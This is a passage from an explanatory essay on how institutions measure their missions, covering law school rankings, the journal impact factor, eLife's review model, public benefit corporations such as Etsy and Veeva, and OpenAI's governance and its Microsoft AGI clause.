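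Ranks now move more from year to year. Texas A&M jumped from 46th to 29th when the formula changed, though the school is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. In April 2026 Yale lost first place for the first time, to Stanford. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) attributes this partly to job figures of 98.4% for Stanford's graduates and 96.2% for Yale's. Yale had 215 graduates that year, so about five more of them in suitable jobs would have closed that gap.

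US News still ranks law schools that refuse to submit data. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reported that the University of Pennsylvania's law school tied for fourth in 2026, its fourth year without submitting data. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026) reports that 157 of 198 schools answered the latest survey, so some of the schools that boycotted it have probably started responding again. In a Kaplan survey cited in the same article, 58% of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some prestige, down from 62% a year earlier.

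The boycott is fairly weak evidence of devotion to mission, because Yale gave up very little. It stayed tied for first place for three more years, and nearly everyone choosing a law school has heard of Yale. A school ranked 90th would have taken a larger risk by leaving and had less chance of changing the formula.

### The journal impact factor

Charities that pay for research depend on the prestige of journals. Wellcome in Britain and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the United States fund science that may take decades to help a patient, and they have to choose among applicants whose work only a few specialists can judge. The name of the journal that published an applicant's last paper is available immediately, along with the journal's impact factor.

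That number is the journal impact factor. Suresh (2025), in *Clarivate has released the 2025 Journal Impact Factors!*, defines it as the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. If a journal published 100 papers in 2023 and 100 in 2024, and other papers cited them 1,000 times in 2025, its impact factor for 2025 would be

1,000 ÷ (100 + 100) = 5.

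Readers can learn little about any one paper from an average like this. Suppose ten of the 200 papers received 60 citations each. The other 190 would share the remaining 400, or about two each, yet all 200 authors could say they had published in a journal with an impact factor of 5. The calculation also gives editors a reason to turn down sound but unexciting work. If the editors had rejected 50 papers that received no citations, the impact factor would have been 1,000 ÷ 150, or about 6.7.

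Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor in the early 1960s to help choose journals for a citation index, and librarians later used it to decide on subscriptions. Hiring and grant committees then began to judge individual scientists by it. Erin McKiernan and colleagues reported in 2019 that 40% of the research-intensive universities in their North American sample mentioned the impact factor or a similar term in their rules for promotion and tenure, and most of these universities supported its use. A young scientist who needs a grant and then a permanent job therefore has good reason to aim for a journal with a high impact factor, even if the charity paying for the work would prefer a careful study in an obscure one.

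The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which scientists and editors drew up in 2012, asks funders and universities not to use journal metrics to judge individual researchers. Wellcome now expects the institutions it funds to commit to the same principle.

### Repeating prominent experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tested whether other laboratories could repeat prominent findings, as they usually should if prestige were a good substitute for reliability. Timothy Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, many of them in leading journals, but completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers.

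Editors and reviewers at the journals had accepted the papers even though none of the 193 experiments was described fully enough for another laboratory to design a repeat without asking the original scientists. For about a third of the experiments, those scientists were unhelpful or did not reply.

The 50 experiments tested 158 effects. Where the original paper reported a positive effect, such as a drug slowing tumour growth, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller than in the originals, and 92% of the repeats found a smaller effect. Errington and colleagues also applied five yes-or-no tests of success to the 112 effects with suitable numbers.

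| Original result | Effects tested | Passed at least three of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 97 | 39 (40%) |
| No effect | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| All | 112 | 51 (46%) |

The project did not repeat experiments from obscure journals, so it does not show whether prominent papers are less reliable than others. Some shrinkage is also expected when journals prefer striking results, because some results are striking by luck. And a repeat can fail because of a small difference in the cells or the procedure, so a failure does not prove the original wrong. The project is still good evidence against treating prestige as proof, because a grant committee that judged findings by the journal's name would have given the same credit to those that held up and those that nearly vanished.

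### eLife gives up its impact factor

*eLife* published these replications. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Max Planck Society and Wellcome set up the journal in 2012 and committed another $26 million to it in 2016, according to EncycloReader. They wanted it to publish the best biology and to be run openly by working scientists. For its first decade it used peer review to accept or reject papers, as other journals do, and it gained a high impact factor. Timothy Behrens, now its editor-in-chief, recalls in FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* that it was getting 600 to 700 papers a month. Behrens disliked seeing authors spend months or even years in review.

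In 2023 *eLife* stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review. Its editors still choose which submissions to review, but the journal publishes every paper it reviews, along with the reviews and a short assessment in standard terms. The terms for significance run from "useful" to "landmark", and those for strength of evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". In a Q&A with *The Scientist*, *eLife*'s executive director, Damian Pattinson, said the aim was to judge scientists by what they publish instead of where.

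In October 2024 Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, stopped adding new *eLife* papers to its main science index. It cited a policy on journals where publication is "decoupled from validation by peer review", according to Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024). HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife's Indexing Status* explains Clarivate's argument that untrustworthy papers could benefit from being indexed. The concern is reasonable, since *eLife* publishes papers that its own reviewers call inadequate. But *eLife* shows that assessment on the paper, a warning that readers of weak papers in conventional journals don't get.

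eLife could have kept its impact factor, last 6.4, by changing its publishing model. Instead, it agreed to send Clarivate only its better-rated papers for a secondary index, and acknowledged that this partial listing meant having no impact factor (eLife, 2024).

Rodgers and Pattinson have since published figures on what happened to submissions.

| Period | Submissions | Per month | Sent for review |
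|---|---|---|---|
| February to December 2023 | 5,590 | 508 | 1,513 |
| 2024 | 6,396 | 533 | 1,719 |
| 2025 | 2,853 | 238 | 1,013 |

These figures help separate the effect of the new model from that of losing the impact factor. Submissions held steady for nearly two years under the new model, though probably below their earlier peak, and then fell 55% in the first full year after Clarivate's decision. Most of the authors who stopped submitting had apparently been willing to accept public reviews and assessments as long as the journal had an impact factor.

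The fall in submissions also varied by country, from 18% in Britain and 23% in France to 40% in the United States, 75% in Italy and 80% in China. Rodgers and Pattinson attribute the differences to how heavily each country relies on impact factors to assess researchers. That is probably right, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences still listed *eLife* as a top journal, so official approval evidently did not reassure many Chinese authors.

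In eLife's *Scientific Publishing*, the editors say quality has held up, because reviewers' ratings were distributed much as before and the share of submissions sent for review rose from 27% to 35%. They take the rise to mean that submissions of weaker papers fell more. That argument is shaky, because editors with half as many submissions may have become less choosy. The steady ratings are better evidence, though the reviewers who gave them work for the journal and might adjust their standards to the papers they see. The editors also say that the drop was smaller than at other journals that lost their impact factors, but most of those journals lost theirs for misconduct.

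Funders have backed *eLife*. In 2026 Wellcome put £2.4 million over three years into the journal's publishing technology. According to an update from eLife (2024), more than 100 funders and institutions, over 95% of those that replied to an enquiry, still consider *eLife* papers when they assess researchers. Research Information's *100 institutions declare support for eLife model* lists Caltech and King's College London among the institutions. However, a university can support the journal in a public statement while its biology department still hires by impact factor. Rodgers and Pattinson admit that such decoupling is common, and a scientist looking for a job has to consider how the department hires.

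*eLife* gave up more than half of its submissions, a much larger sacrifice than Yale made. Funders' support made this possible, since a journal that relied entirely on authors' fees might have closed. *eLife* still had to cut its budget, and it now plans to stop taking new papers under its old system. It has also created a new source of prestige. Rodgers and Pattinson say the terms "landmark" and "exceptional" are becoming "a real badge of honour for researchers". Those terms describe the paper itself rather than the journal, but a busy committee could count them as easily as it once looked up impact factors.

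## Public benefit corporations: what the law asks and what Etsy did

*eLife* could withstand losing its impact factor because the foundations behind it kept supporting it. A listed company depends on shareholders, most of whom bought their shares to make money. Founders who also want it to serve the public must decide, before outside investors arrive, how much of that intention to put in writing. CGAP regretted not doing this when it funded Compartamos.

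A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both use this form. Delaware's version of the law matters most because, as Trellis notes, most listed American companies are incorporated there.

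### What Delaware requires

Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the corporation's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This means having a positive effect, or reducing a negative one, on someone other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, charitable, economic, scientific or almost anything else, and the law sets no minimum size, so a company could name ending malaria or improving software for accountants.

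Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. It does not specify how much weight each should get. Suppose a board can choose between a plan that earns $100 million and one that earns $90 million but does much more for the named benefit. The law allows either choice. In the earlier example of a charity dividing 10 days between fundraising and field work, a similar rule would require the staff to consider both but let them decide how much weight to give fundraising.

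Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. A director whose wealth is mostly company stock can therefore decide how much profit to give up for the public.

Under section 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses the standards as well as reporting the results. The company does not have to publish the statement or use anyone else's standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Vermont Statutes' *Annual benefit report* requires a report every year, which must state the company's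 specific goals or outcomes.

Section 366 sets no penalty for a late or empty statement. Because a private company can send its statement to its shareholders alone, outsiders can't easily find out how many Delaware companies comply, let alone how specific their statements are.

Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $3 billion, they would need $60 million worth of shares. If the same company were listed, they would need only $2 million worth, which a group of committed small shareholders might manage.

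The people the company is meant to benefit have no such right. Under Section 365, a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. If a PBC promised in its charter to provide a town with clean water and then polluted the water, residents could sue under ordinary pollution law, but not over the broken promise unless they bought enough shares.

### Certification by B Lab

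PBCs are easy to confuse with B Corps, which are companies certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that scores companies on their social and environmental performance. A PBC is a legal form, and shareholders can adopt it without anyone outside the company assessing its performance. A company can be a PBC, a B Corp or both.

Allbirds, a shoe company, was both a public benefit corporation (PBC) and a certified B Corp. In a B Lab guide for boards (2021), Allbirds said it considered a broader set of stakeholders by choice, not because being a PBC required it. That seems to conflict with section 365, which requires directors to balance the interests of everyone materially affected. Allbirds had to renew its certification every three years, but it could keep its PBC status without passing any test.

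B Lab's assessments could put some pressure on companies. In 2015 Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, told investors in its *Form S-1*, the prospectus for its share sale, that a new corporate structure might reduce its tax rate. B Lab investigated Etsy's tax practices the next year. Steiner, who covers online selling, reported that B Lab renewed Etsy's certification on condition that the company disclose more about its tax strategy. Delaware's PBC law would not have required Etsy to explain that strategy to the public.

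B Lab also wanted certified companies to adopt the legal form. The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy* quotes B Lab's rule that companies had to do so within four years of their state passing a suitable law or risk losing certification. Etsy's deadline was December 2017.

### Etsy chooses a single measure

Etsy was founded in 2005 and had been a certified B Corp since 2012. It went public in April 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation, which made it harder to keep the certification. Posner (2015) pointed out that converting to a public benefit corporation would now require a shareholder vote with 90% approval, the threshold in Delaware at the time. Shareholders who objected could also ask a court to set a fair price for their shares, under what are called appraisal rights. Converting before the listing would presumably have been easier, because Etsy had fewer shareholders to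 persuade.

| Date | Share price or company value | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, April 2015 | $16 a share, or $1.78 billion | 685 at the end of 2014 |
| New chief executive, May 2017 | $9.75 a share | about 1,000 at the end of 2016 |
| After the reorganization, March 2018 | more than $3 billion | 744 at the end of 2017 |

On 2 May 2017, the investment firm Black-and-White Capital, which owned 2% of Etsy, publicly called on the company to explore a sale. The same day, according to Reuters' *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017), Etsy reported a quarterly loss of $421,000 and announced that Josh Silverman, a board member, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. The shares fell to $9.75 in after-hours trading, 39% below their listing price. Boards seldom choose a chief executive in a day, so this demand probably wasn't the only reason for the change.

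In the year to March 2017, Etsy's active buyers rose from 25 million to 29.7 million and its active sellers from 1.6 million to 1.8 million. But Black-and-White complained that growth in gross merchandise sales, the value of everything sold on the site, had slowed. King (2017), in *Etsy Is Reorganizing Its Workforce, Which Includes More Layoffs*, reported that Etsy would cut about 230 jobs that year, or 22% of its workforce. Silverman told King that the aim was to simplify the organization and focus more on growth, not to save money.

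Silverman also changed what the company measured. It had been tracking about 15 metrics, which he thought had justified many projects of doubtful value. *How Etsy's New CEO Threw Out All of the Company's Key Metrics* (Lashinsky, 2018) quotes him: "I observed that [gross merchandise sales] is the one metric that matters." He had his team rank 800 planned product initiatives by how quickly they could raise that number. About half turned out not to matter much, and 32 became priorities. One of the 32 was telling buyers that Etsy did not share their credit card details with sellers.

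Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that managers are most likely to mistake a measure for the aim when their pay depends on a single measure. Etsy's measure was still connected to its mission. Etsy takes a cut of each sale and the seller gets most of the rest, so higher sales usually mean more income for people who make things. A clear explanation about credit cards, for example, helps sellers as well as shareholders.

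Etsy's shares jumped 20% after it reported its results for the last quarter of 2017. Sales on its site had risen 17.8% from a year earlier, to $1.0 billion, and the company made a profit after a loss the year before. But sales had already grown by 16.7% in the last quarter of 2016, under Dickerson and his 15 metrics, so the growth rate had increased by only 1.1 percentage points.

### Giving up the certification

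In November 2017 Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp certification because it would not become a public benefit corporation. In the announcement, reprinted in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". He argued that an ordinary corporation was flexible enough to serve everyone with a stake in Etsy, and that Etsy succeeded only when its sellers did.

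The reason he gave was accurate but incomplete. No listed company had converted before, and although Delaware had amended its rules since 2015, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on special votes and appraisal rights. The current law has dropped both. But Etsy did not ask its shareholders to vote on conversion, so nobody knows whether they would have refused. The prospectus had warned that losing the certification could harm Etsy's reputation, and the company evidently accepted that risk.

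Silverman promised goals for Etsy's social and environmental impact in place of the certification. Managers would build them into individual performance targets, including his own, and a board committee would review progress. Etsy did publish an impact update, which called economic empowerment the company's "day job" and described its business and its impact strategy as mutually reinforcing. If managers believe that, they have little reason to look for conflicts between the two.

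Matt Stinchcomb, an early employee, was disappointed. "Etsy had the potential to be one of the truly great ones," he told The New York Times (*Inside the Revolution at Etsy*, 2017). Some observers felt that Etsy had given up a lot for very little. That view looked less convincing financially a few months later, when the company was worth nearly twice as much as at its listing.

A factory-made mug sold for $20 adds as much to gross merchandise sales as a potter's mug at the same price, and this weakness in the measure became clearer later. In *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings*, Wahba (2026) writes that Etsy's pursuit of growth brought in resold and mass-produced goods, and that AI-generated art and automated listings then made the problem worse. Sellers complained that such listings ranked above their own work and undercut their prices, and many left. Active buyers fell from a peak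 of about 93 million in 2023 to 86.5 million at the end of 2025.

Etsy's buyers could leave, unlike the people an endowed foundation hopes to help, and their departure gave the company a financial reason to return to its mission. Kruti Patel Goyal became chief executive at the start of 2026, and in October Etsy began requiring most listings to include an unedited photograph of the actual product. That month it reported the first rise in quarterly active buyers in two years, with sales up 9% to $2.65 billion. The photograph rule came too late to have caused that rise. In August, Etsy had also announced about 220 more layoffs, 12% of its staff (McLymore, 2026, *Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan*).

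Becoming a PBC would probably not have prevented any of this, because the board could still have replaced Dickerson, cut the jobs and chosen gross merchandise sales as its measure, as long as it considered the other interests first. Under the current rules, Black-and-White's 2% stake would have been large enough to sue over how the board balanced shareholders' interests against the others, while Etsy's 1.8 million sellers would have had no right to sue as sellers. In 2017 Etsy did clearly lose an outside body that could ask awkward questions about matters such as its taxes.

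### Veeva's benefit statements

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, in February 2021. The insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker are also listed PBCs. Veeva's stated benefit is to offer products meant to make its customers' industries more productive, and to create good jobs where it operates. Almost any successful company that sells to other businesses could claim the same. Veeva publishes a benefit report every year, which is more than Delaware requires.

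Veeva's *2023 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2023) listed four objectives: to make clinical trials faster, cheaper and easier for patients; to support customers' freedom to choose among suppliers; to have 10,000 employees by 2025; and to campaign to end non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival. The jobs objective had a number and a date, so anyone could check whether Veeva met it.

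Veeva missed the target, saying in its *2024 Public Benefit Corporation Report* that it no longer expected to reach 10,000. The 2025 report dropped the number and gave the objective as to "continue to create high-quality employment opportunities for the long term". The 2026 report kept that wording but removed the mention of patients from the trials objective, broadening it to making the "critical functions of life sciences" faster, less expensive and more effective.

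| What Veeva reported | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials that have used its data software | over 500 | over 1,000 | over 1,400 | over 2,000 |
| Agreements giving other firms access to its data and software | over 750 | over 800 | over 800 | over 1,000 |
| Employees | over 6,700 | over 7,100 | nearly 7,300 | nearly 8,000 |
| Target for employees | 10,000 by 2025 | 10,000 by 2025 | none | none |
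| Time to set up a trial database | cut from 12 weeks to 6 or less | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Veeva may have been right to drop its jobs target. It explained that it hired cautiously to avoid layoffs, and hiring 3,000 people to meet a target and then dismissing them would have harmed those workers. But Veeva could have replaced the target with another it might fail to meet, such as a limit on staff turnover.

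Most of the remaining numbers count customers and users. The number of trials that have ever used the software cannot fall, much as the Nature Conservancy still counted its acres when the turtles declined. The closest thing to evidence of faster trials was the set-up time, which came from customers' examples with no comparison group. None of the four reports gives a figure for what a trial costs or how burdensome patients find it, although both were part of the stated objective for three years.

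Veeva's 2025 report announced a goal of $6 billion in annual revenue by 2030 and a goal of creating at least twice that much value for customers and the industry. Accountants can check the revenue, but the report gives no method for measuring the value. It also describes a grant of share options to the chief executive that depends on years of service and the share price, but not on the public benefit.

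The best evidence of Veeva's commitment is its opposition to non-compete agreements. It does not use them, and it has given $250,000 to a group working on reform, testified for a ban in Ohio, and sued Epic Systems, a health software company, over Epic's use of them. A court dismissed that case because Veeva lacked standing. Veeva also gains from the campaign because it can hire from rivals more easily, but rivals can hire its staff too, since it has given up its own non-competes.

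### Protection for directors, or a claim without proof

Supporters of the form say it protects directors who want to put a mission ahead of some profit. Directors of an ordinary company usually have to defend generosity as eventually benefiting shareholders. PBC directors can defend it openly as part of their job, which could matter a great deal if they want to refuse a high bid from a buyer who would abandon the mission. The form may also attract people who care about the mission. In 2025 Veeva reported that over two-thirds of its new hires said its PBC status meaningfully affected their decision to join. Veeva now recommends that AI developers consider the form, and its 2026 report praises Anthropic for using it.

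Critics can object that a company gets a reputation for serving the public without having to show that it does. The law supports this objection, because the same provision protects directors whether they give up profit for the public benefit or the public benefit for profit. Shareholders also elect the board, so they may vote out a director who gives up too much profit, even if a court upholds the decision.

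The protection is useful when directors already care about the mission, but the form does little to make them care. A company can bind its directors more tightly through its charter, which Section 366 allows to require annual public statements, an outside standard and regular certification. Under Section 365, a director's failure to balance the three interests is ordinarily not bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, but the charter can provide otherwise. Anyone assessing a PBC can check its charter to see which of these stricter terms its founders chose.

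## OpenAI: how a mission to benefit humanity acquired dollar figures

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation and accepted stricter terms than Delaware law requires because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on them. Between those years, it tried several ways of combining a mission that nobody can measure with a need for money that grew every year.

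*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to benefit humanity. OpenAI is unusual because it signed a contract that depended on reaching its goal. Its mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Microsoft, its largest investor, stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies had to agree on how to decide whether it had. In 2023 they chose the ability to earn about $100 billion as the criterion.

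### The mission in the tax filings

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". American nonprofits describe their mission each year on Form 990, and the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

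| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and "help the world build" safe AI with "develop and responsibly deploy" it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence, which has neither "safely" nor "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

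The loss of "safely" got most of the attention. The word appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although Fortune (2026) reported that it had been in every filing before the 2024 one. The filings before 2022 included the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 form was the first with no reference to safety.

The absence of "safely" from the new sentence is still fairly weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its aims. The sentence closely follows the mission sentence in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which never contained the word either. The nonprofit's legal mission is in its certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that mission includes the safe development and distribution of AGI.

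The deleted words about financial return are more revealing. OpenAI kept them on its tax form through 2023, although it had been taking investors' money since 2019. For those years the form was a clear case of decoupling. OpenAI then brought the form into line with its practice by removing the words.

### Raising money without a product

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reprints OpenAI's explanation from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. The most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner.

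OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It later said that the second phase of its history began when it "became a product company". By its earlier reasoning, then, its focus changed. The change was not necessarily bad for the mission. OpenAI says it learned from how people used its systems, and a laboratory with no revenue might have fallen behind rivals that cared less about safety.

To take investors' money, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, under the nonprofit's control, and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Very few investors ever make that much, though the early investors in Compartamos, who made about 250 times their money, would have reached such a cap.

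Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that the nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Much of the drop must reflect research moving to the subsidiary, where it continued. Form 990, the tax form that nonprofits file, does not cover whether OpenAI's product serves humanity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told Beaty that this question is equally important, so the tax forms were a poor guide to whether OpenAI was serving its mission.

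### A contract that depended on AGI

Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. This was a good idea for the mission because it would have freed OpenAI from its largest investor just when the technology became most valuable. The two companies agreed to it before such large profits were in sight, when terms like this are easiest to get.

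The difficulty was the Charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a statement of principles, but "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. A system might write software better than any programmer and be unable to fit a pipe. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by ten years about when a system had met this definition. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposing interests, because a generous reading would give OpenAI its freedom, while billions of dollars for Microsoft depended on a strict one.

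A contract has to work even when the parties are in a dispute, so lawyers prefer conditions that a judge can check without needing an opinion about AI, such as a date, a delivery or a sum of money.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the Charter's definition, so a system would have to both outperform people and be able to make that much money.

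The profit threshold came from the profit caps. Microsoft would keep the technology until it could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they had been promised. This is an ordinary thing for an investor to want, but it has very little to do with intelligence. A system that was very good at selling advertisements might have crossed the threshold, while one that discovered a cheap malaria drug and gave the recipe away would have moved OpenAI no closer to it.

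The test was also harder to check than a sum of money usually is, because it required only the ability to generate $100 billion, not actual earnings of that amount. Someone would have had to forecast the profits of a new kind of technology, for a company that was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It is unclear whether a system that could bring in $5 billion a year would have passed because it would reach $100 billion in 20 years.

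Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI came to believe that AGI *is* $100 billion, so this is not surrogation in Choi and colleagues' sense. The measure still mattered, because it let OpenAI out of its obligations to an investor if it built technology that could make investors rich.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also lowered the stakes of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and its access to models and products would run to 2032. A panel addresses the bias of both companies, but it doesn't make the definition of AGI any clearer. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition was unchanged but did not publish it, so the panel might have had to estimate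 profits to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

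| Version | Test | Who could check it | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Nobody, to both sides' satisfaction | A generous reading by OpenAI, a strict one by Microsoft |
| 2023 agreement | Systems can generate about $100 billion in profit | Financial forecasters, roughly | Technology that makes money |
| October 2025 | An expert panel confirms OpenAI's declaration | The panel | Evidence that persuades experts |
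| April 2026 | Fixed dates and a limit on total payments | Any accountant | Nothing to do with AGI |

Each revision made the contract easier to enforce, and the last one removed AGI from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. It is probably healthier that billions of dollars no longer move between two companies on the basis of that opinion. But the AGI clause was one of the few provisions under which an investor would have lost something if OpenAI had succeeded at its mission.

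One commitment that depends on AGI survives, OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics from two advocacy groups, asks how OpenAI would carry out this promise, since the company has said little publicly about how it now regards it. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, but someone would still have to estimate that chance.

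### The board fires its chief executive

Until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit business and owed its duties to the mission rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

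The outcome fits Perrow's view that power goes to whoever can supply what an organization most needs. OpenAI needed researchers and computing power. The board had the legal right to appoint a new chief executive, but it had no substitute for several hundred engineers or for Microsoft's data centres.

However, the episode is weaker evidence of a conflict between mission and money than it seems. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the firing came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. If that is right, the directors were not choosing between safety and profit. They did learn that their formal power was of little use when exercising it would make the staff leave.

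### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and in May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

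The conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are much the same. The most important are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
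- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, and within a year at least one other director, must sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

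The condition on safety decisions goes well beyond the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance several interests but lets them choose the weights. In the earlier example of the charity dividing its ten days, the condition would set the weight on fundraising to zero, but only for certain decisions. Its effect therefore depends largely on which decisions count. Suppose a team wants two more months of testing while a rival is about to launch. The directors must ignore the lost sales if they treat this as a safety issue, but may consider them if they treat it as a scheduling issue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

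The agreement also gives the mission's beneficiaries someone to represent them. The intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation cannot sue over a broken promise, but under Delaware law the attorney general, who is elected by a state of about a million people, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

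Some of the terms are looser than they appear. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Foundation's special shares, and with them its control of the company. The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. The annual report must "demonstrate" progress towards the mission, rather than assess whether there has been any, and the terms specify no measure of progress. No such report had appeared by September 2026.

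### A share of the company in place of the cap

The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit had been entitled to any profits above those caps, and it now owns a fixed share of the company instead. Which arrangement is better for the mission depends on how much money OpenAI makes.

Suppose that the caps came to $100 billion in total and that the business eventually pays out P billion dollars. Under the old arrangement the investors take the first 100, and the nonprofit gets P − 100, or nothing if P is less than that. Under the new one it gets 0.26P. The two are equal when

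P − 100 = 0.26P, so P = 100 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 135.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

This is a big simplification, because the $100 billion covered only the earliest investors, so the true break-even point was probably higher. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would put its value at roughly $5 trillion.

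Still, the table is broadly right. The new arrangement pays the nonprofit more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and it pays sooner, as even Not For Private Gain concedes. But the old one would have paid far more if OpenAI built something that transformed the economy, which is the outcome the mission is about.

### $167 billion, and $41 million in grants

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in assets, more than any other American charity. The figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. That year the Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations.

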